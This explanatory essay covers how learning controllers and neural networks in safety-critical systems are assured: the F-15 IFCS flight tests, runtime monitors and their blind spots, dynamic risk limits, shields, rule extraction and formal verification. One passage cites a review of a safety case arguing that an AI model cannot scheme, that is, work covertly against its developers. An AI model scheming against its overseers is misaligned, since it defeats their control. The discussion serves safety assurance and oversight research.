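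In *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, Bosworth describes a design that separated the learning software from the control laws. The learning software ran on a single computer and belonged to a lower assurance class. The control laws belonged to the highest class and ran on four redundant channels, and the flight control computers also held the safety monitors. The engineers limited the network's weights and set "dead zones" so that small errors caused no learning.

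Before the flights, Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover at half-second intervals through each demanding manoeuvre, which meant 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. They generally refused to fly a test if any run put more than 80 per cent of the design limit load on the airframe. In one simulated case without the floating limiter, the hardover produced 11 g and more than twice the design limit load. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g and the load stayed below the 80 per cent threshold.

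In early 2006 two pilots flew in formation while software held the left stabilator, a tail surface that controls pitch and roll, in a fixed position. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) gives the pilots' ratings of how easily they could hold position precisely, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Stabilator position relative to normal setting | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
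|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The pilots generally found that learning improved the pitch response, but Pilot B experienced roll oscillations in which his corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. Pilot A's two ratings without learning show that a pilot can adapt to a jammed surface, which left less for the network to improve.

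Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll problem to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch response. This weight reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll. In their model, a larger value of another weight would have restored the normal response. The dead zone, which was meant to prevent unnecessary learning, kept that second weight from changing much because the roll errors were too small to get past it, even during the oscillation.

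The monitors apparently did not stop the oscillation either. Bosworth reports that very aggressive pilot inputs caused the only safety disengagements. NASA had designed the monitors to prevent excessive loads and accelerations, and an aircraft can be hard to fly even when both stay within limits. Like the York analysis of rules, an outside monitor depends on a complete list of hazards.

The network did better when the engineers made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* found that learning then improved the aircraft's stability margins, which measure how much further its response could change before it became unstable. However, manoeuvring kept changing the network's weights, so a margin measured at one moment might not hold a minute later. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant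 Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, later concluded that the earlier system had given little or no improvement with simulated control surface failures and was prone to pilot-induced oscillation.

These flights are good evidence that a limiter can contain a sudden bad command, at least in simulation. They also showed that engineers could fly a learning controller with a pilot and a conventional controller in reserve. They provide little evidence about large modern networks or about thousands of hours in service. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, examines ISO/IEC TR 5469, a recent international technical report on AI in functional safety, and concludes that its considerations do not apply as they stand to adaptive controllers like the one on the F-15. The report describes AI as a model that a conventional algorithm consults, for example to make a prediction,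 whereas the F-15 network altered commands inside a feedback loop.

### How much a monitor reduces the risk

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the potential benefit. Suppose a network produces an unsafe output once in 10,000 hours and a monitor misses one unsafe output in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe output gets through once in 10 million hours:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

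Now suppose the monitor is completely blind to 1 per cent of the unsafe outputs and still misses one in 1,000 of the rest. The rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

or about 1.1 in a million hours, 11 times as high as before. Making the monitor ten times better at the outputs it can detect would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the blind spot.

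A shared sensor could easily make the network and its monitor fail together. If a damaged temperature probe reads low, the network adds fuel and a monitor using the same probe allows it. A wrong temperature limit or a hazard missing from the analysis would have a similar effect, even if the monitor's software had no errors.

Learning can also change the result. If the network adapts badly and produces an unsafe output every 100 hours, the final rate rises a hundredfold to about 1.1 in 10,000, even with the same monitor and blind spot. So the claim that the network's contents do not matter is fully justified only if the monitor stops every unsafe output. Otherwise, engineers still need evidence about how often the network will produce unsafe outputs.

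Retraining can make the figures misleading. Suppose it removes 90 per cent of the errors the monitor can detect but none in its blind spot. The network then produces about a tenth as many unsafe outputs, but the number that get past the monitor falls only from 1.1 to 1.01 per million hours.

It is also hard to measure how often a monitor fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one unsafe output in 1,000, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 representative unsafe outputs without a miss. If the network produced one every 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of operation. Engineers can create unsafe outputs artificially, as NASA did with its hardovers, but these may not include the errors that a network will make in operation.

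### False alarms and hazards with no safe fallback

A monitor that acts early enough to prevent every accident will sometimes act when nothing is wrong. Larson and colleagues found that the floating limiter occasionally disconnected the network moments after it engaged, typically because it exceeded the pitch limit in the most severe simulated failures.

Small error rates add up because monitors check so often. A monitor that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in 10 million gives a false alarm, the monitor will interrupt the network by mistake about once every 278 hours. If the network produces an unsafe output once every 10,000 hours, there would be about 36 false alarms for each unsafe output. Operators might start to ignore the alarms or ask engineers to loosen the limits.

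Whether a false alarm is harmless depends on the fallback it triggers. A slow vehicle on a private site can usually brake safely, but shutting off an aircraft engine's fuel to protect the turbine would create another hazard.

The F-15's fallback was its conventional control laws. This was reasonable for the tests because the stabilator was not really jammed. After real damage, though, the network might be the only controller that had adapted to the aircraft's new behaviour. Disconnecting it could return control to laws that were designed for an undamaged aircraft and no longer worked well. Damage can shrink R, the set of states in the switching condition from which the backup can recover, and the monitor may still be using the larger set from before the damage.

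Engineers could design a backup that also handles damage. But as the backup takes on more of the task, it becomes harder to verify, and there is less reason to have the network. Alternatively, they can restrict the network to states from which the simple backup can recover, which may prevent some of the performance gains they wanted from learning.

### Outputs that have no simple check

Outside monitors suit fuel commands because many dangerous commands fall outside known physical limits. A range check can't verify a perception network's answer, such as "there is no aircraft in this image". To detect a missed aircraft, the monitor would need another way of finding aircraft, which is the problem the network was supposed to solve.

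A monitor can partly check the network's output by rejecting a track in which an aircraft appears to jump a kilometre between two images, or by comparing the camera's result with radar. A detector can warn that an image is unlike the training data, but it doesn't check the network's answer. None of these checks would reliably reveal the error if the network consistently missed an aircraft in ordinary-looking images and the radar missed it too.

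Engineers can sometimes design a safety response that doesn't depend on a difficult classification. A car may not need to classify an object ahead as a pedestrian or a bicycle before braking for it. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As Ladkin recounts, the vehicle's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-installed braking system, and Uber's own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

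A separate rule that braked for any solid object in the vehicle's path might have acted earlier. But it would need to distinguish such objects from steam, overhead signs and plastic bags, or it would brake sharply in traffic unnecessarily. Making those distinctions reliably could require another perception network, which engineers would also have to justify trusting.

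## Repeating the hazard analysis during operation

SCANN's bounds, the approval of a fixed network and the thresholds of an outside monitor all come from analysis that engineers finish before the system enters service. These limits can become wrong later even if the engineers made no mistake. For example, a surge margin that protects an engine on an ordinary flight could prevent a pilot from getting the thrust needed to avoid another aircraft.

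The York group reached this view in 2009. Kurd and Kelly, with John McDermid of York and Radu Calinescu and Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford, proposed software that reassesses the risks in flight and gives the controllers new limits. They called this dynamic risk management.

### Limits for normal flight and for emergencies

Kurd and colleagues object that SCANN's bounds suit only one operating context. They give two sets of objectives for the same engine. The surge margin of 6.6 per cent applies only to normal flight. They accept 1 per cent when the aircraft must avoid a collision, and in a later example only 0.5 per cent for the low-pressure compressor. Their figure for turbine blade temperature rises from 813 °C to 1,730 °C. The second temperature is above the melting point of the nickel alloys in most turbine blades, so these numbers are probably illustrative.

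The engine needs different limits for normal flight and for emergencies. Using the emergency limits all the time would run the engine close to surge on every flight for no benefit. A learning controller held to the normal limits might find no setting that gives enough thrust in an emergency. The purpose of a command can also change. For example, maximising fuel flow is a performance goal on an ordinary flight but a safety goal during an evasive manoeuvre.

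Software also can't relax each controller's limits separately, because the engine's controllers interact. Suppose the engine has a surge margin of 4 per cent and the emergency limit is 1 per cent. The fuel controller could use the three spare points if the vanes stay still, and the vane controller could use the same three if the fuel flow stays constant. If both do so and the effects add, the engine will be two points past the surge line.

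### How new limits reach the controllers

The York process starts with monitoring. Sensors measure the state of the engine and its surroundings, and the controllers report their faults, wear and current fuzzy rules. Software then estimates the risk from each known hazard, now and in the near future. Prediction is necessary because the engine keeps changing while the software plans a response. By the time it has found a remedy for a shaft that is turning too fast, the turbine may be too hot. The prediction also gives each plan a "life", after which the software must make a new one.

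The software next writes a safety policy, which specifies what to achieve, why, and which controllers should do it. For an imminent collision, the policy might be to maximise thrust by adjusting the fuel flow and guide vanes while keeping the low-pressure surge margin above 0.5 per cent. Kurd and colleagues suggest lexicographic goal programming as one way to satisfy the goals in order of priority, so that reducing engine wear could never justify a higher risk of collision.

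A genetic algorithm then searches for fuzzy rules that carry out the policy, treating all the controllers together. To save time, it starts from a stored solution to a similar situation. Engineers prepare some of these solutions before the engine enters service, and the software adds others that it finds in operation.

A "safety discriminator" tests each candidate on a detailed engine model and rejects those that would not reduce the risk acceptably. Smoothing functions then move the controllers to the new settings before the plan expires, but slowly enough to avoid damage, for example from the nozzle opening too fast.

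The tests could take too long. If the algorithm tries 50 candidates in each of 40 rounds, and each test takes a hundredth of a second, the search takes 20 seconds. A pilot trying to avoid a collision may not have that long. If a good stored solution reduces the search to four rounds, the tests take two seconds.

### Unexpected and unknown conditions

Kurd and colleagues distinguish unexpected conditions, which analysts can foresee and prepare for, from unknown ones, which nobody thought of. Severe overheating of the turbine blades, for example, is unexpected because regular maintenance should prevent it.

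The York safety argument covers the unexpected kind. It requires engineers to use conventional methods before service to draw up a list of hazards that is meant to be complete. The software can recalculate how likely each hazard is, reprioritise the hazards, and store operating conditions that nobody had catalogued. But it has no method for recognising a new kind of harm, so it repeats risk assessment more than hazard identification.

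People can fill part of this gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning work covertly against its developers. It recommends adding near misses and anomalous behaviour to the hazard log, the working list of known hazards. An engine maker could do the same after an unexplained loss of thrust, though this would help only later flights, not the one where it happened.

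### What the York group built

The framework was mostly a concept, and Kurd and colleagues don't report a test of the whole process. They do show an example of the discriminator accepting and rejecting controller settings, using a simulated Rolls-Royce engine that can include wear and actuator faults. A companion paper, *Towards establishing a self-management architecture for dynamic risk management* (Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, 2009), proposes using the goals of the safety argument to guide the software's design.

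The group lists assurance for the automatic safety policies and the engine model among its remaining work. The safety argument depends on both, so the 2009 proposal sets out a plan for replacing fixed bounds but does not yet show that the replacement is safe.

### NASA's calculation of an acceptable engine risk

NASA researchers worked on a similar idea and put numbers on the trade-off. McGlynn, Litt and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Management Architecture for Emergency Integrated Aircraft Control*, considered letting an engine exceed its normal limits when the aircraft was in danger. They treat engine failure and failure to survive the emergency as independent, which gives

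total risk = 1 − (1 − engine risk) × (1 − situational risk)

Pushing the engine harder raises the first risk and lowers the second, and the software looks for the lowest total.

In one simulation, the aircraft had lost 45 per cent of its vertical tail's effective area, which made it prone to yawing and rolling from side to side. Faster changes in engine thrust could help damp this motion, but they made a compressor stall more likely. Of the five levels of engine risk the researchers compared, 15 per cent gave the lowest total risk.

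The second simulation had an obstacle on the runway during take-off. Again the best choice was an engine risk of 15 per cent, which gave the aircraft enough extra thrust for a more than 95 per cent chance of clearing the obstacle. By the formula, the total risk was still as high as 19 per cent, so such a limit makes sense only when the alternative is worse.

McGlynn and colleagues present their risk estimates only as examples. To estimate the chance of a safe landing with a damaged tail, they assumed no risk where handling was acceptable under military specifications and certain failure where there was no natural stability, then drew straight lines between the two. The studies behind those specifications had hardly examined the region in between, where a pilot might or might not land safely.

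### Recent designs for ships and robots

Researchers have since built more complete versions for slower vehicles. In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) simulated a 36-metre ship entering the harbour at Kristiansund in Norway. Their planner uses a Bayesian network, a model that links factors such as water depth and the course of other ships to the probability and severity of a collision or grounding. The planner calculates a risk score from 0 to 1 at points along each possible route and rejects any stretch where the score exceeds 0.15.

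Suppose the scores at one point are 0.075 for collision and 0.06 for grounding. The planner combines them as 1 − (0.925 × 0.94), or about 0.13, and accepts the point. If shallower water raises the grounding score to 0.09, the total rises to about 0.16 and the planner rejects the point, although neither hazard alone exceeds the limit.

The planner found new routes as another vessel moved through the harbour. Time was again a constraint, because doubling the number of points in the search roughly quadruples the number of risk calculations. The planner also assumes that other ships hold their course and speed until the next plan. Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate the network to accident data, so a score of 0.15 does not mean a 15 per cent chance of an accident. The scores help compare routes but do not show that the chosen route is safe enough.

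A robot that discovers obstacles as it moves needs new safety limits during operation. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to provide them with shields, software that replaces a learned controller's unsafe commands with safe ones. Before operation, engineers calculate a separate shield for each safety rule the robot might need. During operation, the system combines the shields for the rules that currently apply. For ten rules, engineers prepare ten shields instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations.

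Combining shields raises a problem much like that of the interacting engine controllers. One rule might allow only a left turn at some position and another only a right turn, leaving the robot with no permitted command. The algorithm removes such positions from the safe set, then keeps removing positions from which the robot could not avoid those already removed, until there are no more to remove.

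The robot also has to be in a safe position when its limits change. Corsi and colleagues make the shield treat everything beyond sensor range as unsafe and keep the old shield until a new one covers the robot's current position. They proved that this works for stationary obstacles, given a correct model of the robot's motion, and their simulated robot had no safety violations. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than calculating a new shield from scratch. A few seconds may be acceptable for a slow robot but is a long time for an engine close to surge.

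### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Engineers can also keep the limits unchanged and update the safety case. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, trace this idea to a 2015 proposal by Denney, Pai and Habli for dynamic safety cases. Herd and Heinemann's method attaches measurements from operation to individual claims in the safety argument.

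Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. It found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests before deployment, or 95.7 per cent. In a driving simulator, a monitor then checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame fails if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. If r frames pass and s fail, the results give

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

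Ten passes give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Seven passes and three failures give a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and the same uncertainty.

The software combines the results from each set of ten frames with the earlier confidence in the claim. If any frames failed, it also moves some of the belief directly to disbelief. This deliberately gives failures more weight than ordinary statistical updating, in which three failures would hardly change a record of more than 2,000 successes. In the simulations, confidence fell promptly after failures and recovered slowly. After a short night drive, the claim remained uncertain because the monitor had collected little evidence.

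Herd and Heinemann expect the results to be useful to operators, who could add human supervision when confidence falls, to engineers, who could collect new training data, and to regulators, who could review periodic summaries. But the monitor gets the true number of cones from the simulator, and no such count exists on a public road.

A single confidence figure can also hide a dangerous context. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on images from a large driving dataset. It detected about 65 per cent of labelled people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, which gives 25 per cent for fog at dawn or dusk after allowing for the small sample. An operator could then restrict driving in fog or collect more data in those conditions.

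This works only if the system correctly identifies the conditions it is in. Suppose the detector finds 65 per cent of 22 people in clear daytime images, but a faulty fog sensor causes these results to be recorded under fog. The estimated detection rate in fog would rise from 25 to about 44 per cent, although the detector had not improved. Herd and colleagues found the same kind of inflation when they deliberately assigned results to the wrong conditions.

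Engineers can sometimes update a safety case without repeating all of it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that a changed component may need only local checks if it still meets its agreed interface with the rest of the system. A new fuel controller might qualify if it kept to the limits that the vane and nozzle controllers already rely on. If it could demand fuel more quickly than those controllers were designed for, engineers would have to re-examine the claims about all three.

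### Trust in the model

The main objection to dynamic limits is that they require trust in the engine model and the risk estimates instead of the network. Relaxing a limit also leaves less room for error. If the model overestimates the surge margin by 1.5 percentage points, an engine with an estimated margin of 6.6 per cent has a true margin of 5.1 per cent and is still safe, but an engine with an estimated margin of 1 per cent is already past the surge line. The model is also likely to be least accurate in emergencies, where data are scarce.

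Kurd and colleagues answer that monitors and machine learning can keep adjusting the model to match the real engine. The monitors would help with temperatures and shaft speeds, which sensors can measure. But McGlynn and colleagues point out that sensors can't measure the stall margin directly. And if the model itself learns in service, engineers are back to the original problem of showing that its changes are safe.

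The risk estimates do not always have to be accurate. By NASA's formula, if extra thrust cuts the risk of a collision from 90 to 10 per cent, it is worth using as long as the engine risk is below about 89 per cent, so even a poor estimate would usually lead to the right choice. If the thrust cuts the collision risk only from 20 to 10 per cent, the engine risk has to be below about 11 per cent, and a modest error could reverse the decision. Dynamic limits are therefore easiest to justify in extreme emergencies.

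### Who may relax a limit

A false collision warning could make the software give up most of the surge margin on an ordinary flight. A system that can relax its own limits therefore needs a rule for who may authorise the change. In the York framework, the software sets the priorities itself. McGlynn and colleagues would leave much of the control to the pilot and let the software act alone only where it could improve dangerous handling at minimal risk to the engine. A 15 per cent risk would not qualify. But a pilot with a few seconds to avoid a collision can't study a risk estimate, so the pilot would need a very simple way to give permission, such as pushing the throttle past a stop.

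The certifying authority could also approve the emergency limits in advance, along with the evidence required before the software switches to them. The shields of Corsi and colleagues show how software could choose among rules that engineers have already analysed. The ship planner is stricter, because it recalculates the risk but cannot raise the 0.15 limit its designers set. Both arrangements leave the software fewer decisions, but neither provides new limits for a situation that nobody foresaw.

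Software may need permission to tighten a limit as well as to relax one. On an aircraft engine, for example, a lower temperature limit also means less thrust. Requiring permission only to relax limits could work on a ship that can stop.

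## Whether a network's stored knowledge can be read completely enough

The York method protects against a hazard only if the hazard appears in the rules engineers extract from the network. If those rules omit the one combination of inputs that overfuels a hot engine, the analyst cannot grade that hazard or write a constraint to prevent it.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, sets out two requirements for rules extracted from a network. Each rule has the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one", and it must hold for every possible input. The set of rules should also be exhaustive, meaning that it determines the output for every input. Rules can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, "if the turbine is too hot, add no fuel" may hold without exception and still leave the fuel for a cool turbine undetermined.

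Engineers can try to extract rules from the trained network, prove chosen properties of it mathematically, or study the internal signals it uses to compute its answers.

### Extracting rules from weights or from answers

Decompositional methods extract rules from a network's weights. The KBANN-type unit described earlier has two weights of 4 and a bias of 6, so both conditions must hold for it to activate. Deep networks need more steps. DeepRED, which *Bern2Edge* (2026) reviews, goes through the network layer by layer and uses decision trees to describe the hidden units. Substituting each layer's rules into the next can then give rules in terms of the original inputs.

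Substitution can produce millions of rules. Suppose a final rule has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and each condition can be met in four ways, each of which involves three units in the layer below. Substituting gives 4³ = 64 rules with up to nine conditions each. Another layer of the same kind gives 64 × 4⁹, or nearly 17 million rules, before any simplification.

Black-box methods avoid this by ignoring the weights. TREPAN, for example, queries the network with many inputs and builds a decision tree that imitates its outputs. This works on a network of any design, but the tree reflects only behaviour that the queries triggered.

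Researchers judge extracted rules mainly by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Wurm warns that the literature often measures fidelity and similar terms against the training data instead of the network. Accuracy, the share of inputs answered correctly, is a poor substitute for fidelity because the rules and the network can make different mistakes. In one test in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), a network was 96.3 per cent accurate and its extracted rules were 94 per cent accurate. Their disagreement could range from 2.3 per cent of inputs, if the rules repeated all the network's mistakes and added some of their own, to 9.7 per cent, if the two made mistakes on entirely different inputs.

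When researchers measure fidelity, or agreement with the network, they find it well short of complete. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on four small benchmarks, and the best fidelity on each was between 91.5 and 94.7 per cent. Longer rule sets were not necessarily more faithful. On one benchmark, an older method produced about 392 clauses with 87.4 per cent fidelity, while NEUROLOGIC produced six with 90.8 per cent.

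*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after training always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", and includes KBANN in this criticism. It proposes instead a network whose units correspond to logical formulas, so that under stated conditions the formulas describe the network exactly. SCANN's fuzzy rules have a similar advantage because the controller computes its output directly from them. The York claim is therefore much stronger for networks built to be readable than for networks whose rules are extracted after training.

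### How 99 per cent agreement can miss the hazard

Suppose engineers compare a set of rules with a fuel controller on 10,000 samples from ordinary flights, and the two agree on 9,900, a fidelity of 99 per cent. If only 50 of the samples combine a hot turbine with high demand, the rules could disagree with the controller on all 50. Methods that favour short rule sets make this more likely, because covering a rare case adds length and barely improves fidelity.

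The engineers could expose the problem by measuring fidelity separately for hot engines, but they would do that only if they already regarded heat as a hazard. The average would still hide a dangerous response to a combination of conditions that nobody had thought about.

The permitted failure rates leave little room for such gaps. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, point out that a model with 99 per cent accuracy is orders of magnitude away from the 10⁻⁹ per hour required of the most critical systems. Likewise, a controller that computes ten outputs a second would depart from rules with 99 per cent fidelity about 360 times an hour. Even if only one departure in a million were dangerous, a dangerous departure would occur about once every 2,800 hours.

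### Proving a property for every input in a region

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region, not just a sample, or to find a counterexample.

An invented network with two hidden units shows how. Its inputs are thrust demand d and turbine temperature t, both scaled from 0 to 1. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero:

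h₁ = max(0, d − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, d + t − 1.3)

change in fuel = 10h₁ − 10h₂

The property to prove is that the network never adds fuel when t is at least 0.8, whatever the demand.

The program first calculates a rough bound. In this region h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, and h₂ between 0 and 0.7, so the change in fuel cannot exceed 10 × 0.5 − 10 × 0 = 5 units. This bound is too loose to prove anything, because it combines the highest value of h₁ with the lowest value of h₂, and no single input produces both.

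The program then splits the region at d = 0.5. Below that, h₁ is zero, so the network cannot add fuel. Above it, neither sum is negative, and the formula becomes

10(d − 0.5) − 10(d + t − 1.3) = 8 − 10t

which is never positive when t is at least 0.8. The two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds for every input in it, including all those that nobody tested.

If the engineer extends the region down to t = 0.7, the property fails. At d = 1 and t = 0.7, the network adds 10 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.4 = 1 unit. The program reports this input, and the engineer can run the network on it to confirm the violation.

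The leading programs work in much the same way, with better bounds and more careful splitting. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many units cannot switch within a given region, which makes the task far easier in practice. But Wurm proved that checking a rule on a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This means a counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove every rule that holds, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

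### From ACAS Xu to image networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, 300 hidden units and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The original ten properties to verify come from a 2017 paper on a verifier called Reluplex. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 checks. Early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

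*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 cases within a time limit of just under two minutes per case. They proved 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The winning program took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the competition's benchmarks.

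| Networks | Parameters in each | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
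| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny, but their operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results understate what verifiers can do, because those benchmarks exclude the easiest cases.

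Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but these results need confirmation. The benchmark's proposers had mostly excluded cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed, and the organisers judged ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks incorrect.

The VGGNet16 result concerns small changes to the pixels of particular images, so it does not show that verification now works on large networks in general. A proof that the network keeps its answer for one photograph under such changes does not apply to another photograph. For a controller, an engineer can define a region of inputs such as "all demands, with the turbine above 80 per cent of its temperature range". Nobody knows how to define the region of all images that contain an aircraft, so a verifier can't prove that a traffic detector never misses one.

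Even these local guarantees cover only some images. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One recognised 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the test images, a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range, which is less than 1 per cent. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, recognised 57.2 per cent correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer would stay correct under changes of that size for 35.5 per cent. The competition used 60 cases from networks like these, and the winner settled 38. The proposer had chosen 36 of the 60 because an earlier run had taken more than 100 seconds or had timed out.

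### Errors in the proofs themselves

A verifier is also software and can be wrong. One competition benchmark contains cases with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard search methods tend to miss. The organisers judged that the winner gave one incorrect answer on this benchmark and the program that came fourth overall gave eight. They would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would suit certification well, since a proof checker can be much simpler than the verifier.

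Rounding causes a different problem. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the network runs on a computer that rounds them. On a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 of the 50 cases and refuted 16, but two other programs refuted 17, so at least one case must have both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither answer, probably because the violation was smaller than the 0.0001 tolerance they allow on outputs. An engineer can usually deal with this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the hazard analysis requires.

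A proof also applies only to the weights that the program examined, so learning in service raises the further problem of verifying each update.

### A proof answers only the question asked

The invented fuel network passed its test because it never adds fuel to a hot engine. But its formula shows, as the test did not, that at the highest temperature, t = 1, the network leaves the fuel unchanged if demand is 0.3 and cuts it by two units if demand is from 0.5 to 1. A pilot who abandons a landing with a hot engine and pushes the throttle forward would get less fuel than before.

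The proof was correct, but the engineers had analysed overheating and never asked whether the network might reduce fuel when the pilot demanded more. Someone who read the formula could notice this and add the property "higher demand never means less fuel", which a verifier would refute immediately.

The best argument for the York approach is that reading the rules might reveal a hazard missing from the hazard analysis. Verification answers questions already raised in that analysis, though for a small network its answers are far more reliable than any fidelity score.

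The ACAS Xu networks may offer a real example. In 2026 the competition introduced a format that can express comparisons between two runs of the same network. One new benchmark uses it to test 50 monotonicity properties, each requiring that an output always move in the expected direction when an input changes. Four programs found counterexamples to all 50. Researchers had been proving other properties of these networks for years, but those proofs did not reveal the violations. Ladner and colleagues do not describe how the benchmark's proposers chose the 50 properties, so the violations may not be dangerous.

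An analyst reading a network's stored knowledge can overlook a hazard even when it is written there. The fuel network has only two hidden units, yet its odd behaviour is easy to miss in the formulas. It would be much harder to spot in a list of 392 clauses.

Engineers can combine the two methods by extracting rules and then proving each one with a verifier. A proved rule has no fidelity gap, because it holds for the network on every input. They would also have to prove that the rules are exhaustive, because a hazard could lie in behavior that no rule describes. Wurm shows that proving exhaustiveness is at least as hard as checking a single rule. In 2025 he knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although the tools that handle ACAS Xu could probably check many rules on networks of that size.

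### Internal features as evidence

Neither full extraction nor full verification is realistic for a large language model, so interpretability researchers try to understand parts of it. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can recognise, and circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a recognisable computation.

NEUROLOGIC turns a network's internal activity into logical rules. For each possible answer, it finds the units that are most consistently active when that answer applies and sets a threshold for each unit. Each condition in a rule is that a particular unit is above its threshold. To interpret a condition, the method can mask a word in the input and check whether the unit falls below its threshold. If masking "furious" switches off a condition for anger, the condition depends at least partly on that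 word. Geng and colleagues applied this method to a six-layer transformer that sorts Twitter posts into four emotions.

*J-Miner* (2026) recovers rules from language models fine-tuned for yes-or-no classification. With 16 variables read from the model's internal layers, the rules agreed with the model on at least 90 per cent of unseen texts for three of six tasks, including detecting toxic language. For film reviews, the rules needed 32 variables to reach 90.2 per cent agreement. On a sentiment task, rules with 16 variables reached less than 85 per cent agreement.

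These results are impressive for such short rules, but 90 per cent fidelity is weak evidence for a safety case. If a toxicity filter checks a million messages a day, the rules would misdescribe its decision on up to 100,000 of them. The tasks are also narrow, and a model with only two possible answers is much easier to summarise than one that writes open-ended text or code.

NEUROLOGIC's method could also miss hazards, because it keeps only the units most closely associated with each answer, and a hazardous response could depend on the others. It sets its thresholds from existing data, so a unit that detects anger in ordinary posts might respond to something else in an unfamiliar one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions sometimes activate for the wrong class, and that interpreting internal conditions across different tasks remains an open problem.

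A partial reading is still useful for finding hazards, which is a good reason to include interpretability in hazard identification. For example, an analyst might discover that a toxicity filter reacts to words from a particular dialect, even if the rules explain only 90 per cent of the model's decisions. But the York claim also needs evidence that no serious hazard remains, and the unexplained 10 per cent of decisions matters most for showing that.

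### What each method can do now

Formal verification has reached only peripheral parts of language systems. In one competition benchmark, a separate model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network uses to classify the sentence, for example as asking whether the user is talking to a robot. Two programs settled all 1,080 cases and refuted 662 of them. The proofs cover only the small network, not the model that produced the numbers.

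| Method | Small controllers | Image classifiers | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | Exact for some networks built from rules, approximate for most others | Little use for safety, because rules about individual pixels mean little to an analyst | Approximate rules for narrow classification tasks |
| Formal verification | Proofs over wide operating ranges with few inputs | Proofs about small changes to particular images | Proofs about small classifiers attached to a model |
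| Internal features | Less needed, because engineers can often analyse the whole network | Clues to possible hazards | Clues to possible hazards, with unknown coverage |

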